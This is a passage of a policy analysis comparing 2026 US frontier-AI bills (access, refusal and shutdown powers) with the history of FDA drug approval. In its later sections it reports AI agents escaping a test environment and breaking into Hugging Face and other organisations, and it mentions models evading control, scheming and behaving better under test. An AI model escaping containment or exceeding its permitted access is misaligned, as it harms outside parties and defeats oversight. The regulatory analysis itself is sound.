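Changes to the model could also restart the review, because the bill requires a review of substantial modifications and developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. The FDA's 1963 regulations had a comparable rule for amended applications. If such a rule were applied strictly to AI, it could discourage a developer from fixing a fault that the NSA had just found, since the repaired model might have to wait another 30 days.

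Congress could prevent most of this by stating in the bill what starts the 30 days, who decides whether a submission is complete, and how a developer can dispute that decision. The FDA's rules eventually let a drug maker insist on filing over protest. Without a similar rule, a developer that released its model believing the 30 days had passed would risk a court deciding that they had never begun.

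### Compulsory access without a refusal power

Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (S. 5061), introduced in July 2026, would make access compulsory but leave the decision to release with the developer. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, contrasts the bill with the voluntary arrangement in the executive order. The bill (U.S. Senate, *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*) would require a developer to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a model at least 21 days before releasing it. This would include the software needed to run the model and its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds.

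The NSA would then share guidance based on testing, to inform "voluntary vendor actions" against security threats, but it could not require developers to follow it. A developer that provided access on 1 March could release the model on 22 March, whatever the testers had found.

The access clause sets only a 21-day wait, but the penalty clause could be read as requiring every developer to wait for the NSA's guidance, which would bring the bill much closer to requiring approval. A developer that failed to give access on time would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day its model was available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance". The most natural reading is that the fine applies only to developers that broke the access rule. For them, the fine would keep growing until the NSA issued guidance, so the agency's silence would cost them money. A developer could avoid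 enforcement by withdrawing the model and giving access within seven days of a notice from the Attorney General.

The bill covers any model that shows, or could be modified to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new board would develop tests to identify these models. Like a drug maker deciding that its product was not new, a developer could decide that its model was not dangerous enough to be covered, but it would risk a fine if the government disagreed.

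A bill proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test AI models for dangers such as loss of human control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It would cover models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The bill is access-only by design, because the testing programme would produce evidence and options for managing the risks, and Congress would still have to decide what to do with the findings.

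### Emergency orders and shutdowns

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). The bill would require large developers to publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risks and hire independent auditors to check that they followed them. Section 8 would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would not depend on a filing or a waiting period, and the Secretary could use it before or after release, even against a model that a company used only internally.

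Under the bill, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of several listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

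The Secretary could act first through a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. If an order reaches a developer on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If no final order follows, the provisional one lapses by 15 April. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

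Courts could not ordinarily review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, so a developer might lose up to 45 days of use without a judge examining the evidence. The Secretary would carry the burden of proof throughout. This makes section 8 more like the 1962 power to suspend a drug for an imminent hazard than the 1938 procedure for new applications. Weak testing, which was enough to refuse an application under section 505, would not by itself justify an order.

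The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would probably have blocked the June export controls if the department had justified them by citing such a risk. It would not clearly prevent controls with a different purpose, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival. If Congress passed both this bill and Gottheimer's without reconciling them, a developer could argue that the NSA had no authority to hold back a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

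Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after OpenAI revealed that its models had carried out an autonomous hack. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), developers would have to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. On that description, the government could act only after serious harm. In *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* (Office of Rep. Lieu), Lieu also cited the White House's restrictions on OpenAI and Anthropic models as a reason to act.

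### Drafts with a power to block release

In September, Republican Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block a model before release. Companies could challenge such a decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they had published no text. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that they were considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, which would put at least part of the burden of proof on the developer.

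Under a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted since the summer, the Commerce Department would have to ask a court to freeze a model. Independent experts registered with the department would first look for dangers similar to those in the FRONTIER Act, according to Politico's reporting as relayed by the Azerbaijani news agency Report in *В США начали продвигать законопроект о блокировке ИИ* (2026). The FDA similarly had to go to court to seize a dangerous drug already on sale.

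Only one of these proposals resembles the 1962 rule: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would ban AI that could escape human control and create a federal department that would have to approve certain advanced models before developers could deploy them. If the department did nothing, those models would stay unreleased.

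### Comparison with the 1938 Act

The table compares the executive order and the three bills that have the most detailed procedures. Its description of the American AI Security Act is based on MeriTalk's account.

| | 1938 Act | Executive Order 14409 | Warner bill | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to file | Application with safety evidence | None; access is voluntary | NSA access, including weights | NSA access and information on training, tests and deployment | None needed for an order |
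| Deadline | 60 days, extendable to 180 | Up to 30 days of access before release to partners | Access at least 21 days before release | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 | None before release |
| Result of silence | Sale may begin | Release may go ahead | Release may go ahead | Release may go ahead | Release may go ahead |
| Grounds for refusal | Unsafe, poorly tested or poorly made; too little information | None | None | Failure to carry out NSA recommendations | Imminent catastrophic risk |
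| Burden of proof | Maker before sale; government afterwards | Not applicable | Not applicable | No rule reported | Secretary of Commerce |
| Control of use before release | Shipment only to qualified experts for testing | Help in choosing partners, if the developer agrees | None in the access rule | None reported | Orders can cover development and internal use |
| Power after release | Suspension if shown unsafe; seizure through a court | None in the order | Fines if the developer did not give access | New review of substantial modifications | Emergency orders |

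In every column, release is allowed if the government does not respond by the deadline, so on this point none of the three bills would go as far as the 1962 law. The bills differ in what the government could do before the deadline. Warner's bill would give it information, and Gottheimer's would also let it set conditions. The FRONTIER Act would let it stop a model at any time, but only with evidence of an extreme danger.

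Most of these proposals are weakest at controlling use before release, as the 1938 Act was. Like thalidomide, an AI model can do harm before its release, and the OpenAI agent that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July had escaped from a closed test environment. A review shortly before release would come too late to prevent that kind of accident. Officials could use the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act earlier, but only if they knew that a dangerous model existed.

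The review process in Gottheimer's bill would also give the NSA no reported power over a model version after its release. If an NSA tester discovered three days after release that a model could help design a pathogen, the government would have to use another law or wait for the developer to make a substantial modification. The FDA, by contrast, could suspend a drug already on sale if new clinical evidence showed that it was unsafe.

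### The bills after the November elections

None of these bills had become law by December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. An earlier bill with a refusal power failed this way. According to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), senators proposed the bill on 19 December 2024, two weeks before the previous Congress ended. It would have created an office to review models and prohibited the deployment of risky ones.

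| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | In use | Access only |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Access only |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Not enacted | Access only |
| Warner bill | Introduced in July | Access only, with fines for not giving access |
| American AI Security Act | Before two House committees | Refusal power, which lapses if the review is late |
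| FRONTIER Act | Trahan is rewriting it | Emergency orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu plans to promote it in the next Congress | Shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | Talks stalled in September | Refusal power, with a challenge in court |
| Sanders-Casar bill | In committee | Approval before deployment |

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Warner may become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which would help him promote compulsory access. In January, Thune will lose control of the Senate floor and Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee. Their talks with Klobuchar had already run into trouble, and by late September it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill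 before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Trahan and Obernolte wrote the FRONTIER Act, which had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November. Trahan may advance a revised version without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues report that her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal law, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

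Some Republicans are interested in AI legislation. Seven of the 26 founding members of a House AI safety caucus formed in November are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). But Trump's order explicitly avoids mandatory licensing, and he could veto a bill that requires it. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

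## Whether the drug history shows that AI access rules can escalate

Federal officials test some frontier models under voluntary agreements, which give them no power to stop a release. The drug history offers one reason to think that such access-only rules could later escalate. The argument has four premises:

1. Congress started with a weaker rule. Under the 1938 Act, a drug could go on sale if the government did nothing.
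2. Applying that rule gave the FDA experienced staff, files of evidence and public standing.
3. The staff, files and standing helped to produce the stronger rule of 1962.
4. AI access rules would give a government body the same advantages.

One closely matching case would be enough to show that access-only rules can escalate, which is the only conclusion drawn here. It would not show that escalation is likely. The main difficulty is judging how closely the drug case matches AI access rules.

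### The refusal power in the 1938 Act

The FDA could refuse a new drug from the day the 1938 Act was signed, but a drug could go on sale if the agency did not object in time. In 1962 Congress required approval before sale and added lack of efficacy as a ground for refusal. It did not have to create the power to refuse, as it would to turn an access-only AI rule into an approval requirement. The drug history is therefore better evidence about Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which would let the NSA hold a model back if it acted in time, than about Executive Order 14409 or Warner's bill.

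Congress gave officials the power to refuse new drugs in 1938, within nine months of the elixir deaths. A defender of the argument could point to this power, but earlier access played no part in its creation, because officials had no contact with a drug before sale under the 1906 Act. Drug law never had a stage in which officials could examine drugs before sale but not refuse them, so it cannot show whether such a stage helps or hinders escalation.

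The FDA's power to refuse a drug application also gave force to its letters declaring an application incomplete, as in the thalidomide case. A government tester with access to an AI model but no power to refuse its release could send the developer a similar letter, but the developer could ignore it and release the model on the planned date.

The drug law may also be unusual, because some other notification duties never became approval powers. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, for example, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, but they may then go ahead unless it sues to stop them. The drug law is not the only notification rule that escalated, however. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let a maker produce a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency, unless the agency intervened, and in 2016 Congress required the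 agency to make a finding on each new chemical first. But the chemicals law, like the drug law, had let officials block a product from the start.

### What the FDA gained from the 1938 procedure

The FDA still had few reviewers in 1962, but they had handled thousands of applications and learned to find faults in a company's chemistry, animal studies and case reports.

The FDA historian Daniel Carpenter makes the strongest claim for the value of this experience. His *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), a draft marked as preliminary, argues that safety reviews produced a large base of methods and evidence for judging efficacy, and that the FDA had already built much of its present approach to efficacy by the time thalidomide became news. That goes too far, since many drugs of doubtful value reached the market in the 1950s. A later version, *An FDA for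 AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), more modestly attributes the laws of 1938 and 1962 to advances in pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials, combined with particular crises.

Even so, the FDA's experience fits the escalation argument fairly well. The Lutrexin case showed that officials had learned to judge efficacy before Congress let them refuse a drug for lacking it.

### Whether that experience produced the 1962 law

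The FDA's experience influenced the 1962 law. The agency's parent department drafted much of the legislation, and the thalidomide review gave supporters an example of officials doing their job well. But the law's passage also depended on a disaster and on a bill that Kefauver had begun for reasons unconnected with the FDA's reviews. The agency also had staff and files during the chloramphenicol and MER/29 scandals, and neither scandal led to an approval law.

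Staff and files were probably not necessary either. In 1937 the FDA had no experience of reviewing new drugs before sale, and Congress still responded to the elixir deaths by giving it the power to refuse them. Without reviewers in 1960, Merrell would have sold thalidomide in the United States, many more American children would have been born with injuries, and Congress would very likely have passed a drug law then too.

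The FDA's experience had more effect on the content of the 1962 law than on its passage. Officials who had spent years reading applications knew which records, reports and manufacturing controls to ask for, and they could start applying the new rules at once. An AI access rule could prepare officials in the same way, but this evidence suggests it would do more to improve a stronger law than to get one passed.

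### What AI access rules would build

Congress could give AI testers the staff they need. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft published on 4 June, would have established the Commerce Department's testing center in law and given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The files would probably be thinner than the FDA's. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a regulator's ability to set testing rules depends heavily on its control over release. Drug companies run more tests than they otherwise would because they need a favourable decision, and they cooperate because they will need another one for their next product. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes a similar point, citing Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, who has written that people knew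 little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

An access-only rule would require an AI developer to hand over its model, but would give it little reason to pay for further tests that officials wanted. Fines might not change this. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says that large technology firms often treat fines as a budgeted expense. The minimum fine in Warner's bill is $36.5 million for a full year, which a developer with billions in revenue could afford.

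Public standing would also be harder to earn. Kefauver's staff could give the thalidomide story to a newspaper, but Executive Order 14409 makes the assessment of AI models' cyber capabilities classified. If NSA testers found a serious danger, they could brief members of Congress in private, but voters might never hear of it.

Officials could still learn something from access. Carpenter considers what a government could learn by first requiring developers to register their models, including how useful the evidence from minimal disclosure is and what each extra piece of information would add and cost. The violations it detects would also give it a minimum estimate of how often developers break the rule. This is close to the escalation argument, but Carpenter does not assume that the lessons would lead to stricter rules.

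He and Ezell write that "there is no unidirectionality to regulation". The FDA has relaxed some requirements and now approves many drugs on early signs such as tumour shrinkage, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. European regulators, by contrast, began with weaker standards than the FDA and then tightened them.

US policy on AI models has moved toward weaker rules. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report certain test results to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The White House then planned a voluntary access order for May 2026. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the signing on 21 May after objections from Silicon Valley, although the order contained no penalties or licensing. That draft would have allowed up to 90 days of access before release.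 Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* reports that the order Trump signed on 2 June reduced this to a maximum of 30 days.

Carpenter expected AI rules to be easier to reverse than drug rules, because AI does not yet have the professions, laboratories and company departments that grew up around drug approval. A president can also revoke an order more easily than Congress can repeal a law. But the main safety rules in the June draft would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The 1938 Act had no expiry date, so the FDA could keep building experience through years when Congress had no interest in changing the law.

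The two drug laws were also 24 years apart, which is a long time in AI, where developers may release several generations of models in two or three years. That gap does not rule out escalation, because its length depended largely on when the disasters happened. Congress passed the 1962 law less than three months after thalidomide made the news.

Regulatory expertise is slow to build. Carpenter and Ezell write that drug approval took most of a century to develop, and that it took decades to make good use of reports of harm. If Congress reacted quickly to an AI disaster, it might give the power of refusal to officials with little experience using it. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that the most severe AI risks could create conditions that are hard to escape, in which case a stronger law passed after the first disaster would come too late.

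### How well approval suits frontier models

Even if access rules did escalate, that would not show that they should end in drug-style approval. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to stop a company from going ahead based on the results. They find that frontier models lack several of the conditions that make this workable for drugs.

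Drug regulators review a clearly defined product. A drug is a particular molecule, so doctors can combine the experience of thousands of patients who took it. An AI model is harder to define because developers and their customers can retrain it or connect it to new software, and either change can alter its risks. Suppose the government approves a model on 1 March and a customer then links it to a program that lets it run commands on other computers. Officials would have to decide whether the customer had created a new product and whether earlier test results still applied to it.

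Reviewers also need to know what to look for. Drug reviewers know that many medicines can damage the liver, and they can measure how often this happens. AI testers may be unable to estimate the probability of a danger they can describe, and there may be other dangers that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in use. Several of the 2026 proposals define a catastrophe by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage, but testers cannot tell from such a threshold how likely the harm is.

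AI risks can also spread in ways that most drug risks cannot. An abandoned drug usually goes unused, but a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model anywhere. Developers could move to countries with weaker rules, so the paper argues that international coordination matters more for AI than for medicines.

They do not rule out approval, but they do not regard it as a necessary end point. They suggest that governments learn from lighter rules and better tests, and note that officials could detect large training runs by how much computing power those runs use. Approval would also be easier to enforce if high costs limited the field to a few developers.

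The AI Now Institute agrees that the FDA's approach is a poor fit for base models. It thinks the approach works better for specific applications, where a tester can check whether a product does what its maker claims. For base models, it recommends documentation at a minimum and suggests that financial regulation may be a more useful guide. It takes no position on whether to create a new agency.

The institute's main lesson from the FDA is that a company has the strongest reason to comply when it cannot enter the market without the regulator's decision, and that the FDA's power falls sharply once a drug is on sale. If that is right, an access-only rule leaves out the most effective part of the drug system. The institute also wants developers to provide evidence of benefits, as drug makers have had to since 1962. None of the main bills in Congress appears to require this.

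### Objections from critics

In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argue that a single AI regulator would need expertise in every industry that uses AI, from transport to music, and that existing agencies have it. They expect leading developers to help write the rules in ways that raise their rivals' costs. They also note that companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so an assessment could be out of date before officials finished it.

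The drug history supports the concern about cost. Peltzman's figures suggest that the 1962 law reduced the number of new medicines, even if he overstated how much of the decline it caused. But Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval comes from the tests beforehand, not the regulator's decision. The cost of AI approval would therefore depend largely on which tests officials required and how often a developer had to repeat them after changing a model.

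Supporters of regulation partly accept the objection about incumbents. The AI Now Institute calls the FDA a clear example of how regulation can hinder competition, and criticises the movement of staff between the agency and the industry. One remedy is to exempt smaller companies. The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would cover only companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This would spare new entrants the expense, though Anthropic is a leading developer and has its own interest in how Congress writes the rules.

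The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects mainly to the discretion officials have. It argues that the June export controls on Anthropic's models turned voluntary testing into "a licensing system in disguise", with no public standard for what made a model too dangerous to release. It opposes FDA-style approval but thinks the informal system is worse in some ways, because the FDA must give technical reasons and companies can appeal. It wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits what officials can do.

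The June episode is the closest thing to escalation that AI policy has produced. The government forced a company to withdraw two models within weeks of an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. But it used existing export law, and Congress added no new power. The evidence behind the withdrawal also does not seem to have come from the testing programme. According to Cato, Anthropic said that officials had tested the model with it and assured it that the model was safe, and another private company then reported a way around the safeguards. Cato concludes that developers who refuse testing will probably face retaliation, but this case only weakly supports that, because Anthropic said it had taken part.

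Most of these critics and advocates discuss whether drug-style approval would be good, and say little about how a weaker rule might turn into an approval requirement. Carpenter and Ezell discuss change over time the most. Thierer and Chilson touch on it when they warn that turning voluntary audits into a formal process would create "several veto points" for opponents of AI. Their warning is a reason to take escalation seriously, since opponents of licensing also see how a milder rule could lead to it.

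### Whether the 2026 incidents have worked as thalidomide did

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

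| | Thalidomide, 1962 | Hugging Face breach, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad | A break-in at one company |
| Legislation already under way | Kefauver's bill, 15 months after its introduction | Great American AI Act draft, published five weeks earlier |
| First major proposal after the news | Kennedy's amendments, after 19 days | FRONTIER Act, after 7 days |
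| The president's position | Asked for a stronger bill | Suggested he would not sign new AI rules |
| Result 87 days after the news | Kennedy signed the law | No new law |

Obernolte and Trahan could introduce the FRONTIER Act so soon after the breach because they had already written most of it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena 2026) reports that they split their June draft into eleven bills and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast described safety plans, audits and fines in the June draft, but no emergency power to suspend a model. The breach may have led the sponsors to add one, much as thalidomide led senators to strengthen their bill in August 1962. But the Broadband Breakfast report was short and could have omitted a power that was already in the draft. The June export controls also gave the sponsors another reason to include one.

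The breach more clearly influenced other proposals. Lieu unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act in response. In September, Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* linked the Senate talks on blocking unsafe models to reports of AI agents hacking outside systems and warnings from researchers who had left leading companies. On 19 November, three House members from both parties released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would include emergency authority to stop dangerous models. One of them, Sara Jacobs, complained that companies were writing their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

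None of this has become law. Saxena reports that bills from the June package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act, in a different committee, was still waiting for a hearing. Stan reports that Cruz cancelled a Senate committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Congress then had only a few working weeks before the November elections, though it had also faced elections in 1962.

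The difference in harm probably matters most. Baker Botts observed in November that the incidents disclosed by leading developers had caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. A break-in at a technology company is also harder to picture than an injured child. Lawmakers still disagreed about more basic questions, including whether a federal law should override state AI laws, whereas Kefauver's bill had already been through long hearings. On 14 September Trump said existing powers were adequate, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*.

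So far the breach has been more like MER/29, which increased pressure for stronger rules but did not get a bill passed. Five months is too short to settle the comparison, because the 1938 Act took longer than that to pass after the elixir deaths. Pressure on Congress has not faded either. Lau and colleagues report an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has since called for the government to have authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models.

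### Testing and internal use

The July breach happened during a test, and thalidomide reached American patients through the exemption for investigational drugs, so in both cases the harm came from a stage that a rule on release or sale does not cover.

AI models differ from drugs in important ways. A patient in a properly run drug trial can refuse to take part, but Hugging Face had no role in OpenAI's test and no chance to refuse. A consent rule like the one Congress passed in 1962 would not protect such outsiders. Developers can also benefit from an unreleased model by using it to write software or help build the next model, while a drug maker usually earns little from a drug in trials. If Congress required approval only for release, some developers might keep their most capable models internal for longer.

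Carpenter and Ezell leave open whether approval should cover later changes to a model, the operation of a large data centre, or earlier activities such as a large training run. The 1962 drug law suggests a milder step, because its rules for trials were closer to notification than to approval.

Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that wanted to have a thousand agents attempt simulated break-ins on 1 March might first have to send the government a notice describing the model and the barriers between the test and the internet, and naming the person responsible for stopping the test. The developer could start without approval, but officials could object if the barriers looked weak, and the developer would have to keep logs and report any escape. This might not have prevented the July breach, since officials could have missed the same weakness that OpenAI missed, but they would have known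 that the test was taking place and whom to call.

Current proposals mostly cover what happens after someone notices a danger. Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Baker Botts. The SAFE AI outline includes incident reporting, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that a company uses only internally. None of them appears to require notice before a dangerous test begins.

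Such a duty would be hard to enforce. Hospitals, funding bodies and outside statisticians know about drug trials, so a company would struggle to hide one. But an AI developer can run tests with its own staff and computers, and testing a finished model usually takes much less computing power than training it. Unless officials could also inspect developers' records, they would depend on what the developers chose to report, as the FDA depended on Merrell for the names of its doctors.
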